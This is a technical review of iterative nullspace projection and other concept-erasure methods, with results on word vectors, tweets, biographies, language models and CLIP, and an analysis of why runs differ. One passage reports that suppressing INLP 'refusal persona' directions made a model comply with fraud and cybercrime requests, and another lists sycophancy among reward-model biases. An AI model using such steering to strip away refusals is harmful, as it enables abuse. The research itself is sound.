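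For linear regression this is not optimal. Let the rows of $X$ be the vectors and $y$ the values to hide, both centred on zero. The best direction to remove is $X^{T}y$, the covariance between the vectors and the values. Once it is gone, no linear regression can explain any of the variance in $y$. The first round of INLP instead removes the direction of the best regressor,

$$(X^{T}X)^{-1}X^{T}y,$$

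which is generally different. INLP will eventually ruin the regression, but it may use up more dimensions than necessary. If $y$ is a two-valued label, $X^{T}y$ is a multiple of $\delta$, so this is the same problem as in the Gaussian example: the inverse matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, −0.8).

INLP is optimal for objectives that are Rayleigh quotients, $\theta^{T}A\theta / \theta^{T}\theta$ for a symmetric matrix $A$. The direction $\theta$ that maximises such a quotient is the leading eigenvector of $A$. Removing it lowers the attainable maximum as much as removing any single direction can, and the next eigenvector then becomes the maximiser. The best predictor is therefore also the best direction to remove, so removing one direction per round works. Partial least squares has an objective of this kind. For a single label its best direction is again $X^{T}y$, so INLP with that objective would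 hide gender in the Gaussian example after one round, just as Mean Projection does by removing $\delta$ directly.

Classifiers trained with the logistic loss fall outside the family, and Ravfogel and colleagues found no exact solution for them. Shauli Ravfogel, first author of both the 2020 and 2022 papers, has since explained that the second began as an attempt to prove INLP optimal, but that INLP turned out not to be optimal for classification. Removing the subspace that encodes a concept most saliently does not remove the concept from the remaining space. Ravfogel adds that INLP needs to remove many dimensions even when tested on its own training vectors, so poor generalisation to new data does not fully explain the long sequences.

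### Choosing the number of rounds

Researchers have used INLP for different purposes and stopped it at different points. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) used it to estimate how much a restaurant review's comments on food, service, ambiance or noise affect a model's predicted rating. *Reason to Rote* (Du, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" and used INLP to erase information about the intermediate person, here the mentor. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation* (Malik and ElSherief, 2026) used it to look for the directions by which two language models represent an instruction to adopt a persona, such as an assistant that uses emoji.

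| Work | Information removed | Stopping rule | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Gender lean of GloVe word vectors | Fixed number | 35 rounds |
| Ravfogel and colleagues | Gender in biographies, as word counts, FastText vectors or BERT vectors | Fixed number | 100, 150 and 300 rounds |
| Abraham and colleagues | Aspects of restaurant reviews | Fixed number | 10 rounds |
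| Du and colleagues | Intermediate person in a two-step question | Accuracy below 10% | At most 3 rounds |
| Malik and ElSherief | Persona instructions | Accuracy at chance | 18 to 36 directions |

A fixed number of rounds is easy to report and repeat, but it can be more than needed. In Abraham and colleagues' work, classifier accuracy fell to chance after four or five of the ten rounds. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that 10 to 15 rounds were enough to remove linear gender information from the GloVe vectors, fewer than half of the original 35. Ravfogel and colleagues call their choice of number somewhat arbitrary.

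An accuracy threshold adapts to the data, but its meaning depends on details such as the number of classes. Du and colleagues had 20 possible people, so guessing gives 5% accuracy, and their 10% threshold allowed a classifier to do twice as well as that. With 20 classes, three rounds could also remove up to 60 of the 256 dimensions. The procedure was enough to test whether the models used the intermediate person even for wrong answers they had memorised. Erasing the information about that person substantially harmed recall of those answers, especially in the second layer.

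The threshold should also apply to examples the classifier was not trained on. Malik and ElSherief used 350 maths problems, each with and without the persona instruction. One of their models, Llama3-8B, has vectors of 4,096 numbers. With so many more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. If each round trains on a single profession, as in the biographies experiments, the rounds should not stop just because a classifier fails to predict gender among nurses, since gender may still be predictable among surgeons.

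One can also stop when performance on the main task begins to drop. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on tweets, in the setting where the author's race and the tweet's sentiment were most strongly correlated. Sentiment accuracy hardly fell during the first 180 rounds, while the TPR gap between the groups shrank a great deal. After that, both fell faster. They suggest that users decide how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap. This rule lets users see how much accuracy they lose, but one cannot tell from a drop in task accuracy whether the attribute is guarded. Stopping early is also risky when the attribute and the task are correlated.

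The theorem in *LEACE* suggests checking how much of the difference in averages is left, which doesn't require a new classifier. Malik and ElSherief did this for Llama3-8B on pairs of prompts held out from the extraction. For their six personas, 12% to 25% of the difference's length remained after INLP had removed 18 to 23 directions. Linear classifiers scored 49% to 55%, so they could make little use of what remained, and some of it may be sampling noise. The emoji persona had the largest remainder and the highest linear accuracy. Nonlinear classifiers still identified the personas 63% to 79% of the time.

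### Reading structure into the number of rounds

Malik and ElSherief interpret the number of directions as a fact about how a model represents an attribute. They kept the part of each vector that INLP would delete and scaled it up or down to strengthen or weaken a persona, using progressively more directions. With one direction, the model already added an average of 6.6 new kinds of emoji. Using more directions raised the average number of emoji from 9.50 to 13.52. For a persona that refuses requests, INLP found 22 directions. Suppressing the first few was often enough to make the model comply with requests related to fraud or cybercrime, but requests involving physical harm or harassment required suppressing more. Malik and ElSherief conclude that a persona consists of unevenly distributed sub-behaviours.

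These experiments show that the later directions affect behaviour, but they don't show that each one represents a separate aspect of the persona. In the Gaussian example, gender affects only the first number, yet INLP needs two rounds. The second direction, (0.8, 1), captures what remains of the same difference in averages after the first round. Later persona directions could also be remainders of a difference that earlier rounds only partly removed.

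In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test which biases in five reward models a simple linear correction can fix. Reward models score answers so that developers can train language models to produce better ones. For each bias, they trained a logistic classifier on the reward model's internal vectors, removed the classifier's direction from those vectors and trained a second classifier. They argue that if the bias lies along one direction, the second classifier should be close to chance. They measured each classifier's performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance.

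| Bias | AUC before, across five models | AUC after one round |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Position of the correct answer | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Expressed uncertainty | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a wrong or a right user) | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |
| Similarity to a particular model's style | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |

Fein and colleagues class length, position and uncertainty as simple biases, and sycophancy and style as complex ones. The results for position and uncertainty fit this division well, but those for style do not, because in four of the five models its AUC fell to about 0.54 after one round, closer to chance than most of the results for length. Sycophancy was hard to detect even before the projection, so the first round had little to remove. Better evidence for the division comes from their other experiments,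 in which removing one direction usually reduced the simple biases but had inconsistent effects on sycophancy.

A bias that lies along one direction can also fail the test. In the Gaussian example, AUC would fall from 0.88 to 0.63 after the first round, which would look like a bias spread over several directions, even though removing (1, 0) would have hidden the attribute completely. Removing $\delta$ alone is enough to linearly guard any attribute with two values, so a high AUC after one round may mean only that the classifier's direction differed from $\delta$. This could explain the AUC of 0.770 that remained for length in the smallest Skywork model, which Fein and colleagues attribute to an encoding along several directions.

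## What the method removed in tests, and what it left

Ravfogel and colleagues tried INLP on word vectors, tweets and biographies in 2020. Other researchers have since applied it to larger language models and to models that connect text with images.

### Word vectors

The first test used GloVe vectors for 150,000 common words. Ravfogel and colleagues labelled the 7,500 words furthest towards "he" along the he–she direction as male-leaning, the 7,500 furthest towards "she" as female-leaning, and 7,500 with almost no component along that direction as neutral. They held back 30% of these words for testing.

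Before the projection, a linear SVM separated male-leaning from female-leaning words with 100% accuracy, as expected, because a single direction had defined the labels. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, no better than guessing. But a neural network with one hidden layer still got 85.0% right.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether INLP beat the older projection method only because it removes more directions. They stopped INLP after ten rounds and compared the result with removing ten hand-chosen directions, the differences between word pairs such as "mother" and "father". Linear accuracy was 54.4% after removing the learned directions and 80.7% after removing the hand-chosen ones. The comparison may favor INLP somewhat, because ten rounds could remove up to 30 directions if the classifiers had three classes, as in the main run. Still, removing the hand-chosen directions clearly left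 much of the information a classifier could use.

They also repeated the tests that Gonen and Goldberg had used to show the older method's flaws. When a clustering algorithm sorted the strongly gendered words into two groups, the overlap between those groups and the words' original gender lean fell from 100% to 0.31%, on a scale where zero means no relation. Scores on word-similarity tests rose, and the link between gendered names and stereotyped fields was no longer significant in word-association tests.

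INLP did less well on the test of neighbouring words. For each profession, Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of its 100 nearest neighbours had originally leaned towards one gender, and correlated that share with the profession's own original lean. The correlation fell from 0.852 before INLP to 0.734 after it. Some of the remaining correlation may be harmless. "Chemist" should stay close to other scientific words, and if those words originally leaned male, "chemist" will still score as male-leaning, whatever its vector now encodes. The correlation could not fall to zero without moving words away from others of similar meaning. But a system that uses these vectors can still pick up the stereotype from the neighbours.

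### Tweets with a controlled imbalance

To test how INLP affected a classifier's decisions, Ravfogel and colleagues used the tweets from Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, again with dialect as a stand-in for race. DeepMoji, an existing network trained to predict emoji, turned each tweet into a vector, and a small network on top predicted whether the tweet was happy or sad. The researchers then used INLP to remove linear information about race from the small network's hidden layer, and retrained its last layer on the projected vectors.

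The experiment varied how strongly race and sentiment were correlated. At a ratio of 0.8, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. Overall, the two sentiments were equally common, as were the two dialects.

| Ratio | TPR gap, before → after INLP | Sentiment accuracy, before → after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19 → 0.16 | 76% → 75% |
| 0.6 | 0.29 → 0.22 | 78% → 74% |
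| 0.7 | 0.38 → 0.24 | 81% → 66% |
| 0.8 | 0.45 → 0.15 | 84% → 67% |

At 0.8 the gap fell by two thirds, but accuracy also fell, from 84% to 67%. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on this task, so the classifier lost half of its advantage over guessing. Some of that advantage was not worth keeping, because a classifier that recognised only the dialect would be right 80% of the time on such data. At 0.7 the classifier lost about as much accuracy, but the gap narrowed much less.

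In the balanced condition, with a ratio of 0.5, race did not predict sentiment, yet the original classifier still had a gap of 0.19, and INLP reduced it only to 0.16.

### Biographies

The most realistic test used 393,423 of the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues had collected, with 28 professions to predict. About 256,000 served for training and 98,000 for testing. To summarise the gaps in one number, Ravfogel and colleagues took their root mean square over the set $C$ of professions,

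$$\mathrm{GAP}^{\mathrm{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \mathrm{GAP}_{y}^{2}},$$

which gives large gaps extra weight and keeps gaps in favour of men from cancelling gaps in favour of women. They also measured how strongly a profession's gap correlated with its share of women.

| Representation | Profession accuracy | RMS gap | Correlation with share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
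| Summed FastText word vectors | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

For BERT, INLP halved the gap and lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points. With word counts, the gap shrank less and accuracy rose slightly, perhaps because 100 rounds remove only a small part of a vector with one coordinate for each word in the vocabulary.

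INLP left a weaker correlation than deleting words did. De-Arteaga and colleagues had removed names and pronouns from the text and still found a correlation of 0.71 when using summed word vectors. With INLP, the correlation was 0.425, even though words such as "she" and "Mr" stayed in the text. In the word-count version, where the projection's effect on individual words is visible, the weights of "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, but those of some words with no apparent connection to gender also changed a lot.

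*Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) later repeated the test on the same collection and found a much smaller benefit for BERT. INLP reduced the gap only from 15.55 to 13.52 percentage points, and accuracy dropped from 79.89% to 75.65%. With RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, the gap fell from 19.26 to 10.71 points and accuracy fell by 2.3 points. The paper also tested models in which all layers had already been fine-tuned on the profession task. In these, INLP hardly changed accuracy or the gap, which fell from 13.45 to 12.71 points for BERT and from 14.57 to 14.18 for RoBERTa.

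It is unclear why the two results for unadapted BERT differ so much. The number of rounds could matter, and so could whether each round trains on a single profession. Users cannot count on another setup to halve the gap as the 2020 one did.

### Stereotypes in language models

Language models that predict words need different measures from a hiring classifier, which has a clear task and error rate. INLP's results on those measures are mixed. In *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021) compared it with four other techniques on BERT, GPT-2 and two other models. To get gender labels for training, they sorted Wikipedia sentences by whether each contained a male word, a female word or neither.

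Two of the measures were SEAT and StereoSet. SEAT places words in simple sentences and compares, for example, how close male and female terms are to terms for career and family. An effect size of zero means no association. StereoSet uses stereotyped and anti-stereotyped versions of a sentence, such as "our housekeeper is Mexican" and "our housekeeper is American", and records how often the model scores the stereotyped version higher. The ideal is 50%.

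| Model and attribute | SEAT effect size | StereoSet stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, gender | 0.620 → 0.204 | 60.28% → 57.25% |
| BERT, race | 0.620 → 0.639 | 57.03% → 57.29% |
| BERT, religion | 0.492 → 0.460 | 59.70% → 60.31% |
| GPT-2, gender | 0.113 → 0.119 | 62.65% → 60.17% |
| GPT-2, race | 0.448 → 0.447 | 58.90% → 58.96% |

INLP had the best result of all the techniques on both measures for gender in BERT, but it had almost no effect for race and religion. A list of words may be a poor source of labels for these two attributes. If so, the classifiers learned something other than race or religion, and INLP removed that instead. GPT-2's near-zero SEAT score for gender is little evidence for or against INLP, because SEAT detected no significant bias in the unmodified model, although StereoSet did detect a preference for stereotypes.

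Meade and colleagues found that better bias scores often came with worse language modelling, and they conclude that it is difficult to tell whether a technique has worked. For example, a model that chose its completions at random would score 50% on StereoSet, which is the ideal bias score. Performance on separate language-understanding tasks changed little.

Results were more discouraging on a newer multilingual model, Aya-expanse-8B. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied INLP to this model, using English text to find the directions. They then tested it in four languages on pairs of sentences that differ in a few words, with one sentence more stereotyped than the other. Their bias score is the distance, in percentage points, between 50% and the share of pairs for which the model prefers the more stereotyped sentence, averaged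 over gender, race and religion. The score fell from 14.17 to 13.61 in English and from 16.94 to 15.28 in French, but rose from 11.39 to 13.33 in German and from 16.1 to 16.67 in Dutch. Each sample had only 40 pairs, so one pair moves a sample's score by 2.5 points, and the small changes could easily be noise.

INLP did better when Peng and colleagues first compressed the vectors with an autoencoder, a network that encodes its input in fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. They had trained the autoencoder on translated TED talks so that sentences with the same meaning received similar codes in all four languages. When they applied INLP to these 128-number codes, the scores fell to 7.5 in English, 10.56 in French, 6.67 in German and 5.83 in Dutch. Some of the drop may come from the compression, because their main comparison doesn't include the autoencoder without INLP.

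### Models that connect images and text

Vision-language models such as CLIP represent images and captions in the same space, which lets people search for pictures by description. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a debiasing method for these models built around INLP. The method removes a chosen number of INLP directions, then adds the same neutral vector to every representation. Adding this vector keeps the representations in their usual region of the space without restoring any difference between groups.

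They compared this with an earlier method that overwrites the 100 coordinates, out of 512, that best predict an attribute. Overwriting them lowered the accuracy of linear classifiers by less than one percentage point. Removing INLP directions from CLIP's representations of face photographs had a far larger effect:

| Attribute removed and tested | Untouched | 1 direction | 5 directions | 10 directions | Guessing |
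|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race (7 classes) | 71.4% | 71.5% | 27.5% | 19.1% | 14.3% |
| Gender (2 classes) | 94.7% | 92.9% | 67.7% | 59.3% | 50% |
| Age (9 classes) | 60.2% | 60.2% | 30.0% | 29.6% | 11.1% |

Zhao and colleagues found that removing a single direction had little effect, and they take this as evidence that bias occupies a subspace. For race and age, one direction was unlikely to be enough whatever the model had learned, because the averages of seven classes can differ along six directions and those of nine classes along eight. For gender, *LEACE* proves that removing one direction, the difference between the two averages, is always enough. The 92.9% therefore shows that the first classifier's direction was a poor choice, not that gender needs many directions.

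The deeper projections also removed information about other attributes. Removing ten age directions lowered the accuracy for gender to 55.5%, which was lower than after removing ten gender directions. Someone who wanted to hide age but keep gender would have lost both. Removing five directions mostly avoided this, and Zhao and colleagues used five in their tests on practical tasks.

The results there were positive but modest. When three models classified photographs into 52 occupations, the paper's measure of gender disparity fell by 14% to 16%, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 1.4 percentage points. The printed formula for disparity averages differences in prediction rates over the 52 classes, so it could not exceed 3.9 points. The reported values are around 10, so they probably measure differences in accuracy within each occupation. In image searches with gender-neutral captions, the gender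 imbalance among the top 100 pictures fell by 21% to 59%, though it varied widely between runs. Image generation changed least. When the prompt named a profession but no gender, the more common gender made up 83.25% of the pictures from Stable Diffusion XL before the treatment and 78.66% after it. An unbiased generator would score about 62%, because ten pictures per profession rarely split exactly in half.

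### Why nonlinear classifiers still succeed

Suppose women's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and men's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with the two vectors in each group equally common. Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear classifier can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess, and INLP would have nothing to remove. Neither number alone indicates gender, but their product is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, and a small neural network can learn to compute it.

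Real representations contain a lot of information that nonlinear classifiers can still find after INLP. Iskander and colleagues trained a support vector machine with a radial kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, on the GloVe vectors after INLP, and it predicted gender with 94.42% accuracy. Linear classifiers reached 55.03%. On BERT's representations of biographies, the accuracy of a neural network with two hidden layers at predicting gender fell only from 99.32% before INLP to 95.77% after it. The same projection lowered profession accuracy by four points.

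In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote that the same type of SVM scored no better than chance on their projected word vectors. Both results can be correct, because the user must choose the width of a radial kernel, and with a bad width the classifier learns nothing useful. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, found the same problem while testing a simplified version of their own method. Neural networks did no better than chance at predicting the attribute, while an SVM with a narrow kernel reached about 80%. The networks matched the SVM after the number of dimensions was reduced, which showed that the information had been present before and the networks had failed to learn it.

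One way to go beyond linear removal is to keep INLP's loop but replace the linear classifier. Iskander and colleagues train a small neural network $f$ in each round and move every vector to a point where, to a first approximation, the network is undecided:

$$x' = x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert^{2}}\,\nabla f(x).$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the direction in which the network's output rises fastest. For a linear classifier without an offset, the gradient is the weight vector everywhere, and the formula becomes INLP's projection. For a neural network, the gradient differs from point to point, so the vectors move in different directions and keep their full rank. On the BERT biographies, this method reduced nonlinear accuracy for gender to 69.72% and the TPR gap to 9.87 points, and profession accuracy was 78.80%. All three results are better than INLP's, although 69.72% is still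 well above guessing.

Another approach is to transform the vectors first. *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters* (2026) maps them into a larger space of random wave-like features, where some nonlinear patterns become linear, and runs INLP there. In the example above, INLP could find and delete the product of the two numbers if it were added as a third coordinate. Akbari and colleagues object that such methods protect only against classifiers that are linear in the larger space. A nonlinear classifier there may still recover the information, as in the original space.

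### What stronger protection costs

Akbari and colleagues designed Obliviator to make the vectors statistically independent of the attribute. It trains a series of small networks to reduce HSIC, a measure of dependence that, with suitable kernels, is zero only when two variables are independent. A second part of the objective is meant to preserve other information. The method has supervised and unsupervised versions, and only the supervised one uses the task labels.

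A comparison of Obliviator with older methods, including INLP, measured the remaining information by the best accuracy from ten attempts to recover it, three with neural networks and seven with differently tuned SVMs. On unmodified BERT representations, the best of the older methods left accuracy 8 to 12 percentage points above guessing on three datasets, while Obliviator brought it close to guessing on all three.

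The loss of accuracy on the main task depended heavily on the data. On tweets in which race and sentiment were unrelated, reducing the accuracy for race to 55% lowered sentiment accuracy only from 75.38% to 74.53%. When 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English, the same reduction lowered sentiment accuracy from 72.37% to 57.82%. Profession accuracy on the biographies also fell substantially. When gender accuracy was down to about 56% (always guessing "man" gives 53.7%), profession accuracy on BERT had fallen to about 56% without task labels and 61% with them.

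Those last figures come from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), whose method keeps profession accuracy at about 74% with the same level of protection. Classifiers on the untouched vectors reach about 80.5%, so hiding gender from nonlinear classifiers now lowers accuracy by about six or seven points, hardly more than INLP did in 2020 when hiding it from linear ones. The comparison calls for some caution because it uses the best of five seeds for each method.

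Their method is simpler than Obliviator. An encoder turns the vector $X$ into a code $Z$, and a decoder must reconstruct $X$ from $Z$ together with the attribute $C$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the dependence between $Z$ and $C$. Because the decoder receives the attribute separately, the code does not need to contain it, but it does need to contain everything else. For discrete variables the argument fits in one line. If $Z$ is computed from $X$ and is independent of $C$, then

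$$I(X;Z) = H(Z) = H(Z \mid C) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is the information that two variables share. The last term is zero if the decoder reconstructs $X$ perfectly. The code then holds $H(X \mid C)$, the most that any code independent of the attribute can hold.

This guarantee applies to an ideal solution, which training may not reach. It also assumes that the remaining content of a text is independent of the attribute, which is false for biographies, where profession and gender are related. Simai and colleagues tested directly for independence on tweets. In one dataset, the test detected a dependence on race in none of twenty samples of 1,000 tweets, but in 13 of twenty samples of 5,000. A weak dependence therefore remained, though it was far weaker than in the original BERT vectors, where the test detected it in every sample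 of 1,000.

It is unclear whether erasure reduces accuracy less for newer language models. Akbari and colleagues found that Obliviator preserved more profession accuracy on vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than on BERT's, and they suggest that more capable models separate gender and profession better. Simai and colleagues also found higher accuracy after erasure for DeepSeek, at about 76%, but its accuracy started at 84.8%, so it fell by at least as much as BERT's.

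### Why hiding an attribute does not equalise error rates

Decisions based on a guarded vector can still miss more qualified women than qualified men, as in the earlier example of a digit that is correct for every man and random for every woman. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each round on a single task class, which addresses that particular case. Among qualified people, the digit averages 1 for men and 0.5 for women, so a gender classifier would detect the difference.

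INLP does not remove differences in spread. Suppose the vector is a single score that follows a bell curve. The average is 1 for both qualified men and qualified women, but the standard deviation is 2 for the men and 1 for the women. A rule that accepts everyone above zero would accept 84% of the qualified women and 69% of the qualified men. INLP leaves this difference in spread in place because a linear classifier trained with a convex loss cannot use it to predict gender.

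Nonlinear erasure reduces such differences further but doesn't eliminate them. On BERT representations of the biographies, Obliviator lowered the RMS gap from 0.157 to 0.046. On the tweets, it lowered the gap to about 0.09 at every level of imbalance, from 0.38 in the most skewed condition and 0.14 in the balanced one. Removing more information about race did not always make predictions more equal. In the most skewed condition, the difference between the groups' rates of each predicted sentiment was 0.020 when classifiers could predict race with 65% accuracy, and 0.067 when their accuracy was 55%.

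Some of the gap most likely persists because the encoder captures sentiment less well in one of the dialects. In the balanced tweets, race and sentiment are unrelated, so the classifier gains nothing by using race as a shortcut, yet it still does worse on one group. Erasing information about race cannot add information about sentiment that the encoder never recorded. Simai and colleagues write that concept erasure "is not a fairness guarantee" and warn that incomplete erasure can give a false sense of protection.

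## Why two runs can remove different directions

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues conclude their 2020 paper by saying that INLP removes parts of a representation in a "controlled and deterministic manner". Later authors seem to disagree. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that INLP's many projections "introduce random effects". *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, which repeated the BERT experiments on grammar, attributes the differences from the original results largely to random factors such as seeds and starting weights.

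These two papers use "random" in different senses. Haghighatkhah and colleagues mean that the later projections change the vectors much as projections along randomly chosen directions would. The later projections could still remove the same directions in every run. In the replication, the word means that a second run may remove different directions or need more rounds, and only this sense conflicts with "deterministic".

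### What stays the same in every run

Once the classifiers are trained, the remaining computation involves no randomness, which is why Ravfogel and Elazar call the projection deterministic. Anyone who needs identical results every time can skip the training and load one of the matrices that Ravfogel and colleagues released, such as the one from 35 rounds on GloVe vectors.

Training can be deterministic too. Suppose the program minimises a convex loss plus a penalty $\lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$ on large weights, and that two different weight vectors $a$ and $b$ both reach the lowest total. By convexity, the loss at their midpoint is no higher than the average of their two losses. The penalty there is strictly lower, because

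$$\left\lVert \tfrac{a+b}{2} \right\rVert^2 = \frac{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \lVert b \rVert^2}{2} - \frac{\lVert a-b \rVert^2}{4}.$$

If two different weight vectors tied for best, their midpoint would be better than both, so there is only one best weight vector. Training to convergence on fixed data therefore gives the same $w_1$ every time. The projected vectors are then also the same, as is $w_2$, and so on to the last round. Ravfogel has written that the first round trains its classifier to convergence.

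This argument fails without the penalty. Ravfogel and colleagues point out in a footnote that projected vectors no longer span the whole space, so the next classifier has no unique solution unless the program drops the lost dimensions. If the classes are perfectly separable, many directions classify every training example correctly, and the logistic loss has no minimum because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always lowers it. The final weights then depend on when training stops. The male- and female-leaning GloVe words were perfectly separable at the start, though the SVMs trained on them did have a penalty.

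### Where chance enters

One way runs can differ is in their training examples. In the GloVe experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues chose the male- and female-leaning words by a fixed rule but the neutral words at random. They also randomly set aside 30% of the words for testing, then 30% of the rest for development. Each word therefore had a 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% chance of being used to train classifiers, which left about 3,675 of the 7,500 words in each class for training. An SVM is sensitive to this split because its direction may depend on a few outlying words. If two particular words determine the boundary, there is only a 24% chance that both are in the training set.

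Haghighatkhah and colleagues reran the GloVe experiment and got nearly identical results. They reused the original selection of neutral words, so their rerun shows that others can reproduce the procedure, but not how much the results would change with a different selection.

For tweets and biographies, INLP also draws a task class at random in each round, which adds to the variation. If all professions are equally likely, each one gets about eleven classifiers on average in 300 rounds, with a standard deviation of 3.2, so one profession may easily get seven and another fourteen. The word-count version had only 100 rounds, which leaves a 54% chance that at least one profession never comes up, in which case INLP never trains a gender classifier on its members alone. The order of the draws matters as well. Removing a direction learned from nurses may also remove part of what the next classifier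 would have found among surgeons, and the reverse order would give two different directions.

Stochastic gradient descent adds its own randomness because the program shuffles the examples. With a penalised convex loss and suitably shrinking steps, the order of the examples eventually stops mattering, but programs usually stop before then. Ravfogel and colleagues used classifiers from the scikit-learn library, whose stochastic gradient descent classifier stops by default once five passes in a row have failed to improve the average loss by 0.001. Two runs with different shuffles stop at slightly different weights.

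The replication also lists starting weights as a cause. Its probing classifiers were scikit-learn models trained with stochastic gradient descent, which start with weights of zero unless the user supplies other values. If the replication used the same kind of classifier inside INLP, the shuffling is a more likely cause than the starting weights.

Random starting weights can do real harm when vectors have more coordinates than there are examples and training has no penalty. Each training step adds a multiple of an example to the weights, so any part of the starting weights that is orthogonal to all the examples stays there until the end. Call the learned part $u$ and the leftover part $r$, and suppose they have equal length. The classifier's direction is $w = u + r$, and after projecting it out, an example $x$ still has the score

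$$u \cdot x - \frac{(w \cdot x)(u \cdot w)}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, u \cdot x$$

along $u$, because $w \cdot x = u \cdot x$ and $u \cdot w$ is half of $\lVert w \rVert^2$. The round removes only half of the information it found, plus a random direction that had nothing to do with the attribute. The Ben-Israel formula still yields a valid projection here, but it cannot correct a badly chosen direction. Data like those in the persona experiments, with 4,096 numbers per vector and at most 700 prompts, leave at least 3,396 dimensions in which this could happen.

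When a run stops at an accuracy threshold, a small measurement error can change how many rounds it completes. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy is 55% and the user measures it on 100 test examples. The classifier will get 50 or fewer right about 18% of the time, and a user who stops at 50% would then stop while the attribute is still readable. Because the loop checks accuracy after every round, it can stop too early at any of several points.

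Cross-validation on the examples used to fit the directions can give accuracy below chance, even if the attribute remains readable in new examples. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* (2024) proves that after Mean Projection, examples tend to lie close to those with the opposite label. Suppose that after the projection two women have the values 1 and −1 on some feature, and so do two men. Both groups average 0, as intended. If we leave out the woman at 1 and classify her by the nearest group average, the women's average becomes −1 while the men's stays at 0, so she is labelled a man. The other three people are misclassified in the same way, so the accuracy is 0%. The proof covers only Mean Projection, but INLP also fits its directions to a finite sample, so it may show the same effect.

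### How a small difference spreads

Each projection changes the data on which the next classifier trains, so a small difference in one classifier can change which directions are removed later. In the earlier example with two correlated numbers, suppose two runs use the same data, but one trains its first classifier to convergence and gets the weights (1, −0.8), while the other stops early at (1, −0.4). After the projection, the vectors lie along (0.8, 1) in the first run and (0.4, 1) in the second, so the next classifiers cannot find the same direction.

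The best remaining accuracy is 59% in the first run and 56% in the second. If the user has decided to stop below 57%, the second run ends here with one usable dimension left, while the first goes on to another round and removes its last dimension. This difference in outcome results from a difference of 17 degrees between two classifiers.

One extra round rarely does that much damage to real vectors, but it can still do considerable damage when there are many classes. When the attribute is fine-grained part of speech, each round removes up to 45 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, and the replication ran 17 rounds, compared with 13 in the original. Fixing the number of rounds prevents such differences in rank, but two runs can still remove different directions or leave different amounts of the attribute behind.

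### Comparing subspaces instead of vectors

Two runs can remove the same subspace even when their individual directions differ. Suppose run A removes (1, 0, 0) and then (0, 1, 0), while run B removes the same two in reverse order. The cosine between their directions is zero in each round. A third run might remove (0.6, 0.8, 0) and then (0.8, −0.6, 0), neither of which appears in the other runs. All three runs remove the same plane and end with the same matrix $P$. The sign of a direction doesn't matter either, because $w$ and $-w$ give the same projection.

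A fair comparison therefore looks at everything a run has removed. Let $Q = I - P$ be the projection onto the removed subspace of one run and $Q'$ that of another, with $k$ independent directions removed in each. One measure of their overlap is

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(QQ')}{k},$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The overlap is 1 if the subspaces are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal. For a single direction it is the squared cosine.

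Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space overlap by $k/d$ on average. This is about 0.12 for 35 directions out of 300, but 0.96 for 738 out of 768. An overlap of 0.96 between two runs that each removed 738 directions would therefore be no evidence that they removed the same information.

The count of removed directions can also be misleading, because some directions may repeat others. In the replication's experiments on hidden words, INLP removed 738 directions for grammatical relations, but the rank of the test vectors fell only from 760 to 335. Unless rounding errors inflated the measured rank, at most 433 of the 738 directions were independent. With 433 independent directions, the overlap expected by chance would be 0.56 instead of 0.96. Anyone comparing runs should therefore compute $k$ from the final matrix, not from the number of rounds.

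### Why later directions are less stable

As INLP removes more of an attribute, it becomes harder to find a reliable direction for what remains. The difference between the class averages is a convenient substitute for the classifier's weights because its sampling error is easy to calculate. Mean Projection removes this difference, which is equivalent to running INLP with a classifier that assigns each vector to the nearest class average.

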